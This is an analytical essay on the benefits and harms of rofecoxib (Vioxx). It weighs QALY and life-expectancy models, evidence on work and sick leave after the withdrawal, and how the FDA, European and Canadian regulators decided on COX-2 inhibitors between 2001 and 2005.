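Gastrointestinal and cardiovascular risks often occur together. In Dutch general practice, 40.4 per cent of patients starting rofecoxib already had cardiovascular disease, according to *The trade-off between cardiovascular and gastrointestinal effects of rofecoxib*. Doctors were evidently favouring the drug for people with stomach trouble, who had about twice the odds of starting rofecoxib rather than another NSAID. But among those starting it, patients with a stomach history had 1.9 times the odds of cardiovascular disease.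 The drug seemed most suitable for patients aged 60 or over with arthritis and a stomach history, and more than 61 per cent of those starting it in this group had cardiovascular disease.

### Net benefit in quality-adjusted life years

In a simple count of events, a bleed and a heart attack are equally bad. Health economists avoid this by converting both into quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). They give each state of health a weight, or utility, from 1 for full health to 0 for death, and multiply it by the time a person spends in that state. A year at 0.8 is 0.8 QALYs. A bleed that lowers someone's utility by 0.4 for a month is a loss of 0.4 ÷ 12, or about 0.03 QALYs.

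The incremental net benefit of a drug is the difference it makes to this total:

incremental net benefit = QALYs saved by avoiding stomach events − QALYs lost to added heart disease

A positive result favours rofecoxib over the comparison drug. The Office of Health Economics presented this method at a 2007 London workshop as one of four that drug regulators could borrow from economics and decision science.

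Lynd and colleagues applied it to rofecoxib in 2010, using the data that the American and Canadian expert panels had reviewed. They simulated arthritis patients taking rofecoxib or naproxen for a year, any of whom could have a stomach or heart event, and weighted the outcomes with utilities that reflect society's preferences. In the base case, rofecoxib produced 0.0002 more QALYs per patient than naproxen, which is less than two hours of full health.

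To allow for uncertainty, they then ran the model repeatedly, each time drawing a value for every input from a range of plausible values. The average benefit was 0.0022 QALYs, about 19 hours, with an interval from −0.0005 to 0.0051. Rofecoxib did at least as well as naproxen in 94 per cent of runs.

The 94 per cent is how often the result was not negative, and nearly all the results were tiny, so it is not a strong endorsement. The base case is indistinguishable from zero. The outcomes of individual simulated patients had a standard deviation of 0.415 QALYs, so even the average of a million patients would be uncertain by 0.0008 QALYs either way, four times the reported benefit.

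All the runs also used a one-year horizon. If a 58-year-old dies of a heart attack halfway through the year, the runs count a loss of only half a QALY, though the person may have lost 20 years of life. The loss from a fatal bleed is undercounted in the same way. But people who survive a heart attack often have a damaged heart and a higher risk of another attack, while most people who survive a bleed recover, so the short horizon probably favours rofecoxib.

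Because the result is so close to zero, small changes in the utility weights also matter. In VIGOR, 3.5 per cent of patients on rofecoxib and 4.9 per cent on naproxen stopped treatment because of indigestion, nausea or similar symptoms, a difference of 14 per 1,000. If such symptoms lower utility by 0.05 for three months, avoiding them adds 0.18 QALYs per 1,000 patients, almost as much as the base-case benefit. One additional death halfway through the year would more than cancel that gain.

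### Life expectancy

In *Effects of rofecoxib and naproxen on life expectancy*, Choi, Seeger and Kuntz (2004) reached the opposite conclusion. They also started from VIGOR, but followed the consequences of stomach events and heart attacks over a lifetime. Life expectancy was 4.4 months longer on naproxen than on rofecoxib for a 58-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis, and 7.8 months longer for a man of that age, whose heart risk is higher. They put the probability that naproxen gave the longer life at 92 per cent for women and 98 per cent for men.

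The analyses therefore favoured different drugs, each with more than 90 per cent apparent certainty. The time horizon is probably the main reason they differed, but the length of treatment matters too. Even if each extra heart attack in VIGOR shortened a patient's life by ten years, a year of treatment would shorten the average patient's life by only about three weeks. A loss of 4.4 months therefore implies many years of treatment, or heart attack rates well above those in VIGOR. The average American user took rofecoxib for about five months.

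Choi and colleagues also calculated how much the risks would have to change for rofecoxib and naproxen to be equal. For women, the risk of stomach events would have to be 70 per cent higher, or the risk of heart attack 40 per cent lower. For men, the stomach risk would have to be 4.4 times as high, or the heart attack risk 70 per cent lower. The margin for women isn't large, given VIGOR's high dose and small number of heart attacks. The case for naproxen is stronger for men with an ordinary stomach risk.

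Their analysis seems to me the better guide for someone choosing a drug to take for decades. For short-term use, it is more reasonable to conclude from both that the average difference was small and that a patient's own risks mattered more.

### Other ways to protect the stomach

Both analyses compared rofecoxib with naproxen alone, but doctors could also prescribe an older NSAID with misoprostol or a proton pump inhibitor, which reduces stomach acid, to help protect the stomach. VIGOR excluded patients who needed either protective drug, so it could not test this combination. Jenkins and Seligman wrote in 2005 that data comparing the combination with COX-2 inhibitors were lacking.

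At the rates seen in VIGOR, if the added drug prevented 57 per cent of the complicated stomach events on naproxen, the combination would match rofecoxib without the six extra heart attacks. If it prevented only 30 per cent, rofecoxib would still avoid about four more stomach events than the combination, but with the six extra heart attacks. The combination could therefore be the better choice for many patients even if it prevented fewer stomach events than rofecoxib. Its likely weakness is bleeding from further down the bowel, which rofecoxib also halved but which reducing stomach acid would not be expected to prevent.

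The comparison with naproxen also made rofecoxib look better for the stomach. *What do we know about communicating risk* collects estimates of the risk of serious stomach bleeding compared with taking no NSAID. A review of older studies put it at 4.0 times for naproxen and 1.9 times for ibuprofen. Later studies put rofecoxib at about 2, close to the review's figure for ibuprofen, though one of them put ibuprofen at 4.1. For cardiovascular events, one set of estimates was 1.26 for rofecoxib, 1.07 for ibuprofen and 0.98 for naproxen. If these figures are right, someone who switched from ibuprofen to rofecoxib may have accepted a higher heart risk for little or no extra stomach protection. But the comparison is probably unfair to rofecoxib, because people often take ibuprofen at low doses and doctors tended to give rofecoxib to patients already prone to bleeding.

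Moore, Derry and McQuay (2007) looked beyond rofecoxib in *Cyclo-oxygenase-2 selective inhibitors and nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*, which collected large studies of five COX-2 inhibitors. They counted 439 complicated stomach events in 49,006 person-years (9.0 per 1,000) and 948 heart attacks, strokes and vascular deaths in 99,400 person-years (9.5 per 1,000). Because the rates are so similar, the same percentage change in either risk affects about the same number of people.

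### Pain relief

None of these calculations include any benefit from better pain relief, because VIGOR found no such advantage over naproxen. Patients rated their arthritis on a scale from 0 to 4, and their scores improved by 0.53 points on rofecoxib and 0.51 on naproxen.

At the FDA's public hearing in February 2005, many patients said that COX-2 inhibitors were the only drugs that controlled their pain, while a few described heart attacks or other serious harm (Center for Regulatory Effectiveness' *Open Public Hearing*). Garthwaite cites insurance data in which users of COX-2 inhibitors were 57 per cent less likely than users of older NSAIDs to stop their medication.

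The hearing could not show how common such experiences were, because people who had done well on the drugs had the most reason to attend and those who had died could not testify. The insurance data are also hard to reconcile with VIGOR, in which patients did not know which drug they were taking and 29.3 per cent stopped taking rofecoxib, compared with 28.5 per cent who stopped taking naproxen. Patients in ordinary practice may have stayed on COX-2 inhibitors partly because they expected more from a new and heavily advertised drug.

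But two drugs can have the same average effect and suit different people. Controlled trials in patients for whom another NSAID had failed would settle whether this is true of NSAIDs, and Jenkins and Seligman found none. They still accepted the widespread belief that patients respond differently as part of the case for keeping several drugs available.

### Work and sick leave after the withdrawal

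If COX-2 inhibitors helped some people more than the alternatives did, the withdrawal should have made it harder for those people to work. Garthwaite tested this with a national survey of medical spending. He compared Americans aged 55 to 75 who had joint conditions with others of the same age, before and after September 2004. This difference-in-differences design removes any trend that affected both groups equally.

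Among people surveyed both before and after the withdrawal, the share of those with joint conditions who were working fell by 2.3 percentage points relative to those without. Their use of COX-2 inhibitors fell by 10.2 points, because many people also stopped taking Celebrex and Bextra. If losing the drugs explains the whole change in work, it lowered the employment rate of those who stopped by 22 percentage points (2.3 ÷ 10.2). About 40 per cent of people with joint conditions had been working, so more than half of the workers who stopped taking the drugs would have left their jobs.

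That effect is surprisingly large for drugs that relieved pain no better than naproxen in a trial. The estimate is also very uncertain. It was significant only at the 10 per cent level, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a gain of about 3 points to a loss of 48. Garthwaite suggests that those still taking the drugs in 2004, after years of bad news about them, were those who benefited most, and that some may only have retired a little early. He found no similar fall among people with heart or lung conditions, so a general decline in work among the chronically ill is a less likely explanation.

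He put the lost wages at $19 billion in the first year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from $0.5 billion to $38 billion. The central figure appears too high even if the 22 points are right. He applied the effect to everyone in this age group who had been working and taking a COX-2 inhibitor, about 19 per cent of those with joint conditions, but only about half of them stopped taking the drugs. Counting only those who stopped gives about $10 billion. Neither figure subtracts the value of the heart attacks avoided.

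Norwegian records provide better evidence because they cover far more people and span both the arrival and the loss of the drugs. In *Missing work is a pain*, Bütikofer and Skira (2015) linked sick leave and disability records to health surveys that had asked people around the age of 40 about chronic joint pain, then compared those with and without such pain from 1998 to 2008. The journal version (2018) reports that sick days among people with joint pain fell by 7 to 12 per cent when the drugs became available. After the withdrawal, sick days rose by 12 to 16 per cent, and the probability of receiving disability benefits in a given quarter rose by 6 to 15 per cent.

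These people had been taking about 2.5 days of long-term sick leave a quarter, so the increase was roughly a third of a day per person. That average includes the many who never took a COX-2 inhibitor, so the effect on users must have been larger. Norway also reserved the drugs for patients with stomach problems, who had the fewest alternatives.

Bütikofer and Skira found no effect when they tested false dates, several years too early, for the drugs' arrival and withdrawal, or when they looked at leave to care for a sick relative. But joint disease tends to get worse with age, so people who had joint pain at 40 might have fallen further behind their peers by 50 in any case. This could help explain why the withdrawal seemed to matter more than the arrival, and why the effect on disability benefits appeared only in mid-2006 and was still growing in 2008. The fall in sick days when the drugs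 arrived is the opposite of what such a trend would produce, though, and it is the best evidence that the drugs helped some people to work.

### What patients took instead

In Norway, 40 per cent of rofecoxib users switched to another COX-2 inhibitor within three months, according to Bütikofer and Skira. About 20 per cent moved to opioids, and that share doubled in 2005, when the national health system stopped paying for the remaining COX-2 inhibitors. A third received no prescribed painkiller in the first three months, but only 13 per cent were without one two years later. In the American survey, people with joint conditions who had used rofecoxib were about 9 percentage points more likely than others to take Celebrex after the withdrawal.

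Patients who switched to another COX-2 inhibitor may have kept much of their heart risk, and those who returned to an older NSAID without stomach protection took on a higher risk of bleeding. Opioids cause drowsiness and carry a risk of dependence. But the Norwegian figures don't show how much opioid use the withdrawal caused, because they have no comparison group and about a third of long-term rofecoxib users were already receiving opioids.

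### Why the number of users matters

Suppose a drug prevents b serious events per patient and causes h. Among N similar patients, it prevents N × b events and causes N × h, so the ratio of benefit to harm is b ÷ h whether N is a thousand or ten million. The number of people who take the drug therefore doesn't change whether it is worth taking for each of them.

This holds only if the new users resemble the old ones. In the illustrative table above, with a relative risk of 2, a million patients with high stomach risk and low heart risk would avoid 17,000 stomach events in a year and have 2,000 extra heart attacks. If advertising then brought in four million people with low stomach risk and high heart risk, the five million users together would avoid about 29,000 stomach events and have 50,000 extra heart attacks. The drug would then do more harm than good overall, even though its effect on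 the first million had not changed.

The drug's net effect is the benefit minus the harm per user, multiplied by the number of users. It therefore grows with the number of users, and so does the harm from a wrong decision. Over 10,000 person-years, the interval that Lynd and colleagues calculated runs from a loss of 5 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) to a gain of 51. Scaled up to the roughly 8 million person-years of American use, it runs from a loss of 4,000 to a gain of 41,000. A large heart-safety trial costs about the same however many people take the drug, so it is much easier to justify for a widely used one.

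The harm from wrongly withdrawing a drug also grows with the number of people who use it. If two million people take a drug that prevents two more serious events per 1,000 users a year than it causes, withdrawing it leads to 4,000 more events a year. If the drug instead causes two more than it prevents, leaving it on sale does the same harm. Jenkins and Seligman faced this problem in 2005, when they warned that acting on wrong conclusions could itself harm public health, but that waiting years for better data was not an option.

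## How regulators decided, from the 2001 review to the 2005 votes

The FDA never ordered rofecoxib off the market. It approved the drug in 1999, took almost two years to get the VIGOR results onto the label, and was planning no further restriction when Merck withdrew it in September 2004. The FDA's most far-reaching decisions, in April 2005, concerned the NSAIDs still on sale.

### The 2001 review

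The FDA gave rofecoxib a six-month priority review because the drug seemed likely to cause fewer stomach problems than existing NSAIDs. Kweder told the Senate Finance Committee in November 2004 that the original data, from about 5,000 patients on rofecoxib, had shown no increase in heart attacks or strokes. But there were too few events for the FDA's medical reviewers to conclude much. They had already said more heart studies were needed, according to The Pink Sheet's *Vioxx Cardiovascular Safety Raised Concerns During Original NDA Review*.

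Merck sent the VIGOR results to the FDA in June 2000, seeking to remove the stomach warning from the label and to sell the drug for rheumatoid arthritis as well as osteoarthritis. The agency's reviewers agreed that rofecoxib had caused fewer serious stomach events than naproxen. Shari Targum, a medical officer in the FDA's heart and kidney division, reviewed the cardiovascular data separately and reported on 1 February 2001. *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* (Berman, 2021) quotes Targum's objection that no prospective placebo-controlled trial supported the theory that naproxen protected the heart. Targum wrote that, on heart safety alone, naproxen "would be the preferred drug". Janet Woodcock, a senior FDA official, later agreed in PBS's *FDA's Dr. Janet Woodcock* that there had been "very little evidence" for the theory about naproxen.

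The FDA's Arthritis Advisory Committee discussed rofecoxib on 8 February 2001, a day after discussing celecoxib and the CLASS trial. Two members of the agency's cardiology committee joined the discussion. The advisers thought rofecoxib could stay on sale but doctors should know about the VIGOR results. They also asked the FDA to make sure trials already under way could measure heart attacks and strokes properly.

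Berman accuses the committee of avoiding its responsibility to acknowledge the risk, and argues that a different outcome would have prevented rofecoxib's approval. But the FDA had approved the drug 21 months earlier, so the committee could only have recommended restrictions or withdrawal. The committee also acknowledged the risk by asking for a warning to doctors. A fairer criticism is that neither the committee nor the FDA acted against long-term use of the 50 mg dose that VIGOR had tested.

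### Promotion before the label changed

Merck had more than 3,000 sales representatives promoting rofecoxib to doctors. According to Representative Henry Waxman, the day after the advisers met, Merck told these sales representatives in a bulletin not to start conversations about the meeting or about VIGOR. His account is in the House Committee on Government Reform's *Risk and Responsibility* (2005), the record of a May 2005 hearing.

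If a doctor asked about heart attacks, a representative could show a "cardiovascular card". It listed the rate of cardiovascular death as 0.1 with rofecoxib and 0.8 with older NSAIDs, which made rofecoxib look eight times safer. The figures came from trials before approval, in which only 265 patients had taken 50 mg a day for six months or more. The card left out VIGOR, in which about 4,000 patients had taken that dose.

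Steven Galson, the acting head of the FDA's drug centre, told the House committee that the card broke no rules. He said the agency could require a company's promotional material to match the approved label, but the label did not yet mention VIGOR. He accepted that the card did not reflect what the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published.

On 17 September 2001, seven months before the label changed, the FDA sent Merck a warning letter about promotional talks, a press release and remarks by sales representatives. It accused the company of minimising the heart findings in VIGOR and of presenting the naproxen theory without making clear it was unproven. The FDA called Merck's claim of a favourable cardiovascular safety profile "simply incomprehensible" and told the company to correct the impression it had given doctors.

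So the agency could challenge misleading promotion without waiting for a new label, at least when it knew about the promotion. It received tens of thousands of pages of promotional material and only spot-checked them. In 2005, it could not tell the House committee's staff whether anyone had ever checked the card.

### Negotiating the label

The new label took effect on 11 April 2002, fourteen months after the advisers' meeting. The House committee's chairman, Tom Davis, said the negotiation with Merck took six months, which suggests that the FDA spent about the first eight on its own review. Lourdes Villalba, the medical officer who had supervised the rofecoxib application, said in California Healthline's *FDA Advisory Committee Meetings on Safety of COX-2 Inhibitors Begin* that officials were not "sleeping behind the wheel" during that time but were reviewing a lot of data that they had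 to put into context. Those data included interim results from the Alzheimer's trials and a three-month comparison with naproxen in about 6,000 patients, neither of which had shown a clear increase in risk.

Galson conceded that the negotiation had taken too long. One disagreement was over whether the label should present the VIGOR results in a Kaplan-Meier curve or a summary table, and the final label had no curve. A Kaplan-Meier curve plots the share of patients who have had an event by each point in the trial, so doctors could have seen the gap between rofecoxib and naproxen widening. A summary table gives only the totals. Jenkins told the House Committee on Government Reform that the FDA's reviewers and Merck had disagreed about whether the risk changed over time, which affected the choice of format.

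The label also stated that the significance of the heart findings in VIGOR and two placebo-controlled trials was unknown. Waxman suggested that Merck had wanted this sentence and the FDA had not, and compared it to tobacco companies' use of scientific doubt. Jenkins replied that such wording was common on FDA-approved labels. The sentence reasonably described the evidence in April 2002, but it would have been equally reasonable in February 2001. Uncertainty about the cause of the VIGOR result was therefore a poor reason to leave the result off the label for another fourteen months.

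Senator Grassley asked why the label listed the heart information under "Precautions" instead of the more prominent "Warnings". Kweder answered that the distinction was not very helpful and that the agency was about to merge the two sections, according to the Senate Finance Committee record. The label also advised against long-term use of 50 mg, and the FDA approved 25 mg a day for rheumatoid arthritis. Graham told the senators that the label changes had "absolutely no effect" on how often doctors prescribed the high dose.

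### Why there was no dedicated heart trial

The FDA had no clear power to order a heart-safety trial, but Jenkins gave the House committee mainly practical reasons why the agency didn't get one. Few people with arthritis would accept a placebo for long. Merck was already running large placebo-controlled trials in people with colon polyps and early Alzheimer's disease, where a placebo was ethical and practical. The agency chose to work with Merck on how those trials recorded heart attacks and strokes.

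That plan eventually produced the answer, because APPROVe was one of the trials, but the timing depended on studies that Merck had designed for other purposes. A trial in arthritis patients could also have compared rofecoxib with several older NSAIDs, without a placebo. It would have shown whether another painkiller was safer, though not how much risk rofecoxib added compared with no treatment. In 2005 Jenkins himself recommended a trial of this kind for celecoxib. In 2002 Merck drew up a protocol for a study of cardiovascular outcomes, according to *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information*, but no dedicated trial had reported results by the time of the withdrawal.

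Kweder went further than Jenkins in defending the agency. She told the senators that the findings behind the withdrawal "resulted from FDA's vigilance in requiring these long-term outcome trials". This overstates the FDA's part, because Merck began APPROVe in 2000, before the advisers had met, to test a new use for the drug. The agency contributed by pressing for careful monitoring of heart events and requiring Merck to send in the data.

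### Merck withdraws the drug

Merck contacted the FDA on 27 September 2004 to ask for a meeting about APPROVe. At the meeting the next day, Merck said it had decided to withdraw rofecoxib, and it told the public on 30 September. The FDA had neither demanded the withdrawal nor started proceedings to end the drug's approval.

In August 2004 the agency announced that it had widened the drug's approved use to include children with rheumatoid arthritis. According to Graham, none of the senior officials at a meeting on 22 September thought there was a rofecoxib safety problem to deal with. They knew about VIGOR and several observational studies that had linked the high dose to heart attacks, but not about the APPROVe results. Merck itself learned only the next day that the trial's safety board wanted to stop treatment.

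### David Graham and his managers

Graham did one of those studies with Kaiser Permanente, and the FDA helped pay for it in 2001 and 2002. On 11 August 2004 he gave his supervisors a draft poster for a conference in Bordeaux. In it he concluded that doctors should not prescribe the high dose and patients should not take it.

Graham and Kweder gave the Senate Finance Committee different accounts of what followed. Graham said that managers pressured him to change his conclusions and threatened to stop him from presenting the work. One manager suggested that Merck needed to know the results. The director of the Office of New Drugs wrote in an email that Graham should change his conclusions because the FDA was "not contemplating" a warning against the high dose.

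Kweder described an ordinary scientific review. She said colleagues had questioned the study's design and statistics, which the poster did not explain in detail, and had doubted that the evidence justified a complete ban on the high dose. The label already recommended taking the high dose for no more than five days. According to her, Graham then voluntarily revised his conclusions and presented the poster with a disclaimer that some of its statements were not necessarily FDA policy.

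Kweder had a point that Graham's estimate for the high dose came from very few patients and showed little about the risk to someone taking 50 mg for a few days after dental surgery. But VIGOR and an earlier study in Tennessee had also found a higher risk at that dose, and doctors had kept prescribing it despite the advice on the label. The director's email, as Graham reported it, is harder to defend than the scientific criticism, because the agency's plans have no bearing on whether a study's conclusion is correct.

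Graham told the senators that a medical journal had accepted his paper but that managers had not cleared it for publication. Kweder said that discussions of his report were continuing. *The Lancet* published the study in early 2005.

Graham blamed the agency's structure. The Office of New Drugs approved medicines and also decided what to do if they later proved harmful, so to act against a drug, its staff had to admit that an earlier decision might have been wrong. The Office of Drug Safety could only try to persuade them. Kweder confirmed that final decisions rested with the Office of New Drugs, but said that the two offices worked closely together and that disagreement was a normal part of science. Giving one office both tasks can be justified, because someone has to weigh benefits against harms, but it doesn't remove the conflict Graham described.

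### How certain a regulator should be

Graham also objected that the FDA treated a drug as safe until it was 95 per cent certain that the drug was not. He said that by the same standard, the agency would regard a pistol with bullets in 90 of its 100 chambers as unloaded.

The comparison misdescribes the statistical test. A result at the 5 per cent significance level does not mean that there is a 95 per cent chance that the drug is harmful. It means that a harmless drug would produce a result at least that extreme no more than 5 per cent of the time. But Graham was right that a regulator should not wait for the same degree of certainty whatever the consequences. Suppose that *p* is the probability that a drug does more harm than good, *H* is the damage from failing to act if it does, and *W* is the damage from acting if it does not. Acting is better when:

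p × H > (1 − p) × W, or p > W ÷ (W + H)

If acting on a false suspicion is as bad as failing to act on a true one, the regulator should act once the suspicion is more than 50 per cent likely to be true. Waiting for 95 per cent makes sense only if acting wrongly is 19 times as bad as failing to act. A warning usually does much less damage than a withdrawal if the suspicion is false, so it should need less evidence.

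VIGOR had met the usual standard for statistical significance by 2000, but the FDA still hesitated over rofecoxib, mainly because the trial had no placebo group and tested only the high dose, and because other trials had not shown the same result.

### The February 2005 votes

The FDA brought two advisory committees together on 16–18 February 2005 to consider rofecoxib, celecoxib and valdecoxib (Bextra), along with the older NSAIDs. All 32 voting members agreed that the three COX-2 inhibitors raised the risk of heart attack and stroke, but they disagreed about whether the benefits still justified selling the drugs.

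The advisers voted 31 to 1 for celecoxib, 17 to 13 for valdecoxib with two abstentions, and 17 to 15 for letting rofecoxib return. These were votes for restricted use. The Hospitalist's *FDA Now Reviewing Panel's Nod to COX-2s* reports that the panel wanted to eliminate the 50 mg dose of rofecoxib, keep only the lowest dose, 12.5 mg, and limit treatment to short periods. For valdecoxib, it wanted a ban on use in heart surgery patients, and several members opposed treatment beyond six months because nobody had studied longer use.

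A week later *The New York Times* reported that ten of the members had past financial ties to the drugs' makers. It used records from the Center for Science in the Public Interest, an advocacy group that often criticises the FDA and the drug industry. California Healthline's *10 Members of FDA Advisory Committee on COX-2 Inhibitors Had Past Ties* gives the ten members' votes on valdecoxib and rofecoxib, and the totals imply their votes on celecoxib:

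| Drug | All members (for–against) | Ten members with company ties | Remaining members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celecoxib | 31–1 | 10–0 | 21–1 |
| Valdecoxib | 17–13, 2 abstentions | 9–1 | 8–12, 2 abstentions |
| Rofecoxib | 17–15 | 9–1 | 8–14 |

Without the ten, the panel would have rejected both valdecoxib and rofecoxib. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Ten members picked at random from the 32 would favour rofecoxib by 9 to 1 or more only about 0.6 per cent of the time.

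That does not show that money changed anyone's vote. The Hospitalist reports that rheumatologists' votes decided the outcome in favour of rofecoxib and valdecoxib. Rheumatologists treat people in chronic pain, so they may value a wider choice of drugs, and they are also the doctors whom makers of arthritis drugs are most likely to hire. The members with ties also supported the products of competing companies. A consultant for Pfizer had no obvious financial reason to bring back Merck's drug, although general sympathy with the industry could have led them to favour both companies' drugs.

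Eight of the ten said that their ties had not influenced them, and the other two declined to comment. Columbia Journalism Review's *Science in the Public* (2005) also reports that one member, the neurologist John Farrar, doubted that the FDA could find good experts who had never spoken to a drug company. Galson made much the same argument to the House committee and added that federal employees without industry ties made the final decision.

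These are reasonable arguments for allowing some members with ties, but not for hiding the details. At the meeting, an FDA official had read a statement saying that any conflicts were "mitigated" because the discussion was general and no product was up for approval. Yet the panel went on to vote on three named products. Alastair Wood, who chaired the panel and voted against both rofecoxib and valdecoxib, thought the agency should have disclosed the ties.

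### The reasoning in the April 2005 memo

In a memo on 6 April, the day before the FDA announced its decisions, Jenkins and Seligman set out their recommendations. They first compared the drugs with placebo. The main evidence of increased cardiovascular risk came from APPROVe for rofecoxib and from APC, a similar trial in people with colon polyps, for celecoxib. Other long placebo-controlled trials of both drugs had not found the same increase. Valdecoxib had no long-term trials, but in two short trials it had roughly doubled the risk of serious cardiovascular events after coronary bypass surgery. Although these patients are very different from people with arthritis, Jenkins and Seligman thought it reasonable to assume, until a trial showed otherwise, that long-term use of valdecoxib carried a risk similar to that of the other two drugs.

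They then asked whether one drug was worse than another, and decided that they could not rank the drugs from the data. But Wood, the panel's chairman, had told reporters that the votes amounted to a "clear ranking", with celecoxib the safest. The cardiologist Steven Nissen pointed out that 25 mg of rofecoxib had raised blood pressure and the risk of heart failure in APPROVe, while the increase with celecoxib had appeared at higher doses than most patients took.

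The trial results for each drug varied too much to rank the drugs reliably by their risk of heart attack and stroke, which supports the memo's caution. Nissen's argument was stronger for heart failure and blood pressure, and the memo listed both as matters to settle before rofecoxib could return to the market.

The next comparison was with older NSAIDs. Only VIGOR had clearly found a COX-2 inhibitor to be worse. Jenkins and Seligman inferred that at least some of the older drugs must also raise the risk, because:

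risk of older NSAID against placebo = risk of COX-2 inhibitor against placebo ÷ risk of COX-2 inhibitor against older NSAID

If a COX-2 inhibitor multiplies the risk by 1.4 and does no worse than ibuprofen, then ibuprofen also multiplies it by 1.4.

The calculation works only if both comparisons hold for similar patients and doses, and it gives implausible results if taken literally. Patients in CLASS took 400 mg of celecoxib twice a day, the dose that had a relative risk of 3.4 in APC, and fared about as well as patients on ibuprofen or diclofenac. The calculation therefore implies that the two older drugs more than triple the risk, whereas the Kaiser study had estimated ibuprofen's relative risk at 1.06. The calculation was good evidence that the older drugs might be harmful, but not of how harmful they were.

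Jenkins and Seligman therefore presumed a "class effect", meaning that they would treat every NSAID as raising the risk until long-term trials showed otherwise. They exempted aspirin, because trials had shown that it prevents heart attacks in some patients. They wanted to keep doctors from assuming that switching a patient from celecoxib to ibuprofen removed the risk. But a uniform warning gives doctors little help in choosing between drugs. Several of the advisers had opposed identical wording for this reason, since naproxen seemed to do better than the others.

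### Different decisions for drugs with the same presumed risk

Once all NSAIDs were presumed to carry the same heart risk, the decision on each drug depended on its other benefits and harms. Celecoxib could stay on sale for "properly selected and informed patients". The FDA asked Pfizer to add a boxed warning with the celecoxib trial results and to commit to a long-term study comparing celecoxib's safety with that of naproxen and other drugs.

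Valdecoxib also caused rare but serious skin reactions that were unpredictable and could be fatal. It had no proven advantage over the more than 20 other NSAIDs on the market. Jenkins and Seligman wrote that the heart risk alone "would not be sufficient to warrant withdrawal", because nothing showed that it was worse than with other NSAIDs. Because of the added risk of skin reactions, the FDA asked Pfizer to withdraw the drug, and the company agreed to suspend sales.

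In the memo, Jenkins and Seligman applied the same reasoning to ketorolac (Toradol). This older NSAID already had a boxed warning against use for more than five days, but it was the only one that doctors could give by injection for pain. Patients who could not swallow tablets had no equivalent, so Jenkins and Seligman favoured keeping it. Rheumatologists on the panel had argued that valdecoxib should also remain as an option for informed patients. Jenkins and Seligman answered that one more option added little when there were so many others, though they did not rule out limited access through a research programme.

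The agency asked the makers of all prescription NSAIDs except aspirin to add a boxed warning about heart attacks, strokes and stomach bleeding. Pharmacists would give patients a leaflet with each prescription, and the labels would rule out use straight after coronary bypass surgery. The boxed warning could limit advertising, since the required information about harms is hard to fit into a consumer advertisement.

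Ibuprofen, naproxen and ketoprofen remained available without a prescription. Their non-prescription doses were usually well below the prescription maximum, and the packaging limited use to 10–14 days unless a doctor advised otherwise. Short trials had shown no increase in heart attacks, although they had been designed mainly to test pain relief. Jenkins and Seligman believed these would be the first drugs sold without a prescription while their prescription versions carried a boxed warning. They asked for clearer information and stronger reminders about dose and duration.

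No action on rofecoxib was necessary, because Merck had already withdrawn it. To sell it again, the company would have to apply with a new label. The memo recommended another advisory meeting before any decision, but Merck never brought the drug back.

### Where the number of users came in

When Jenkins and Seligman discussed whether to wait for better data, they saw an "urgent public health need" for decisions, because heart attacks and strokes are serious and a very large number of people take NSAIDs. If the warnings were justified, each year of waiting for better trials would expose millions more people to a risk they did not know about.

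This is different from demanding a lower risk per patient because a drug is popular. A regulator that wanted to do that could set a maximum number of extra cases a year, *T*, and divide it by the number of users, *N*:

permitted excess risk per user = T ÷ N

Under a limit of 1,000 extra cases a year, a drug with one million users could cause at most one extra case per 1,000 users annually, and a drug with ten million users at most one per 10,000.

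The memo contains no such limit. Under one, non-prescription ibuprofen would have been a natural candidate for the strictest treatment because so many people take it. It received the mildest instead, because Jenkins and Seligman expected a low dose taken for a few days to carry minimal risk. They judged each drug by its benefits and harms to the people taking it, and used the size of the market as a reason to act quickly.

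In his Senate testimony, Graham gave more weight to total harm. He had started his study because he feared that a small added risk could harm tens of thousands of users, and he considered the question urgent because so many people took the drug. But he also thought that no individual patient should take the high dose.

### Europe and Canada

The European Medicines Agency announced measures on 17 February 2005, while the American advisers were still meeting. It also found a class effect, but only for the COX-2 inhibitors. It told doctors to stop prescribing these drugs to anyone with coronary heart disease or a previous stroke, and to stop prescribing etoricoxib to patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. Other patients were to take the lowest effective dose for the shortest possible time. In June, the agency's final review extended the first restriction to people with diseased arteries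 in the legs. Valdecoxib also left the European market.

European regulators thus excluded the patients with the highest background rates, among whom the same relative risk adds the most cases. The FDA mostly left the choice to doctors and patients. The benefit of excluding high-risk patients depends on what they take instead. If the FDA was right that older NSAIDs carry a similar risk, switching a heart patient from celecoxib to diclofenac would achieve little and might increase the risk of stomach bleeding.

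The expert panel advising Health Canada voted 12 to 1 in mid-2005 that rofecoxib could return to the market, a much more favourable result than the American panel's vote. It thought the drug's heart risk was no worse than ibuprofen's. The two panels reviewed largely the same trials but differed over how to weigh an uncertain risk against a benefit for some patients, a question the trial results could not settle.

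### Whether the FDA acted too late

The evidence changed a good deal between 1999 and 2004, a period the FDA's critics usually treat as one long delay.

| Date | Evidence available | What it justified |
|---|---|---|
| May 1999 | No increase in risk in the approval trials, but few events | Approval, with a follow-up study of heart risk |
| June 2000 | VIGOR: 2.4 times as many clotting events on 50 mg as on naproxen | A prompt warning about the high dose |
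| Mid-2001 | Placebo-controlled trials together suggest an increase of about 35 per cent, at the edge of significance | A dedicated heart-safety trial |
| April 2002 | The same trials suggest about 40 per cent, now statistically significant | A stronger warning for all doses and limits on long-term use |
| August 2004 | Several observational studies also find a higher risk at the high dose | Removing the high dose |
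| September 2004 | APPROVe: twice as many clotting events on 25 mg as on placebo | Withdrawal or severe restriction |

The charge is weakest for the 1999 approval. Graham cited Study 090, a Merck trial in which heart attacks increased nearly sevenfold on a low dose, but it was a single short trial, and the approval data as a whole showed no increase. Topol's *Failing the Public Health* criticised the FDA for waiting until February 2001, almost two years after approval, to hold its advisory meeting. But the agency received the VIGOR data only in June 2000, so only the eight months after that need explaining.

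The rows for 2001 and 2002 require more caution because they rely on pooled analyses that outside researchers published years later. The FDA could have combined the trials itself, but it did not know the results of Merck's own analysis of deaths in the Alzheimer's trials. The interim data it had from those trials seemed reassuring. It would be unfair to blame the agency for not withdrawing rofecoxib in 2002.

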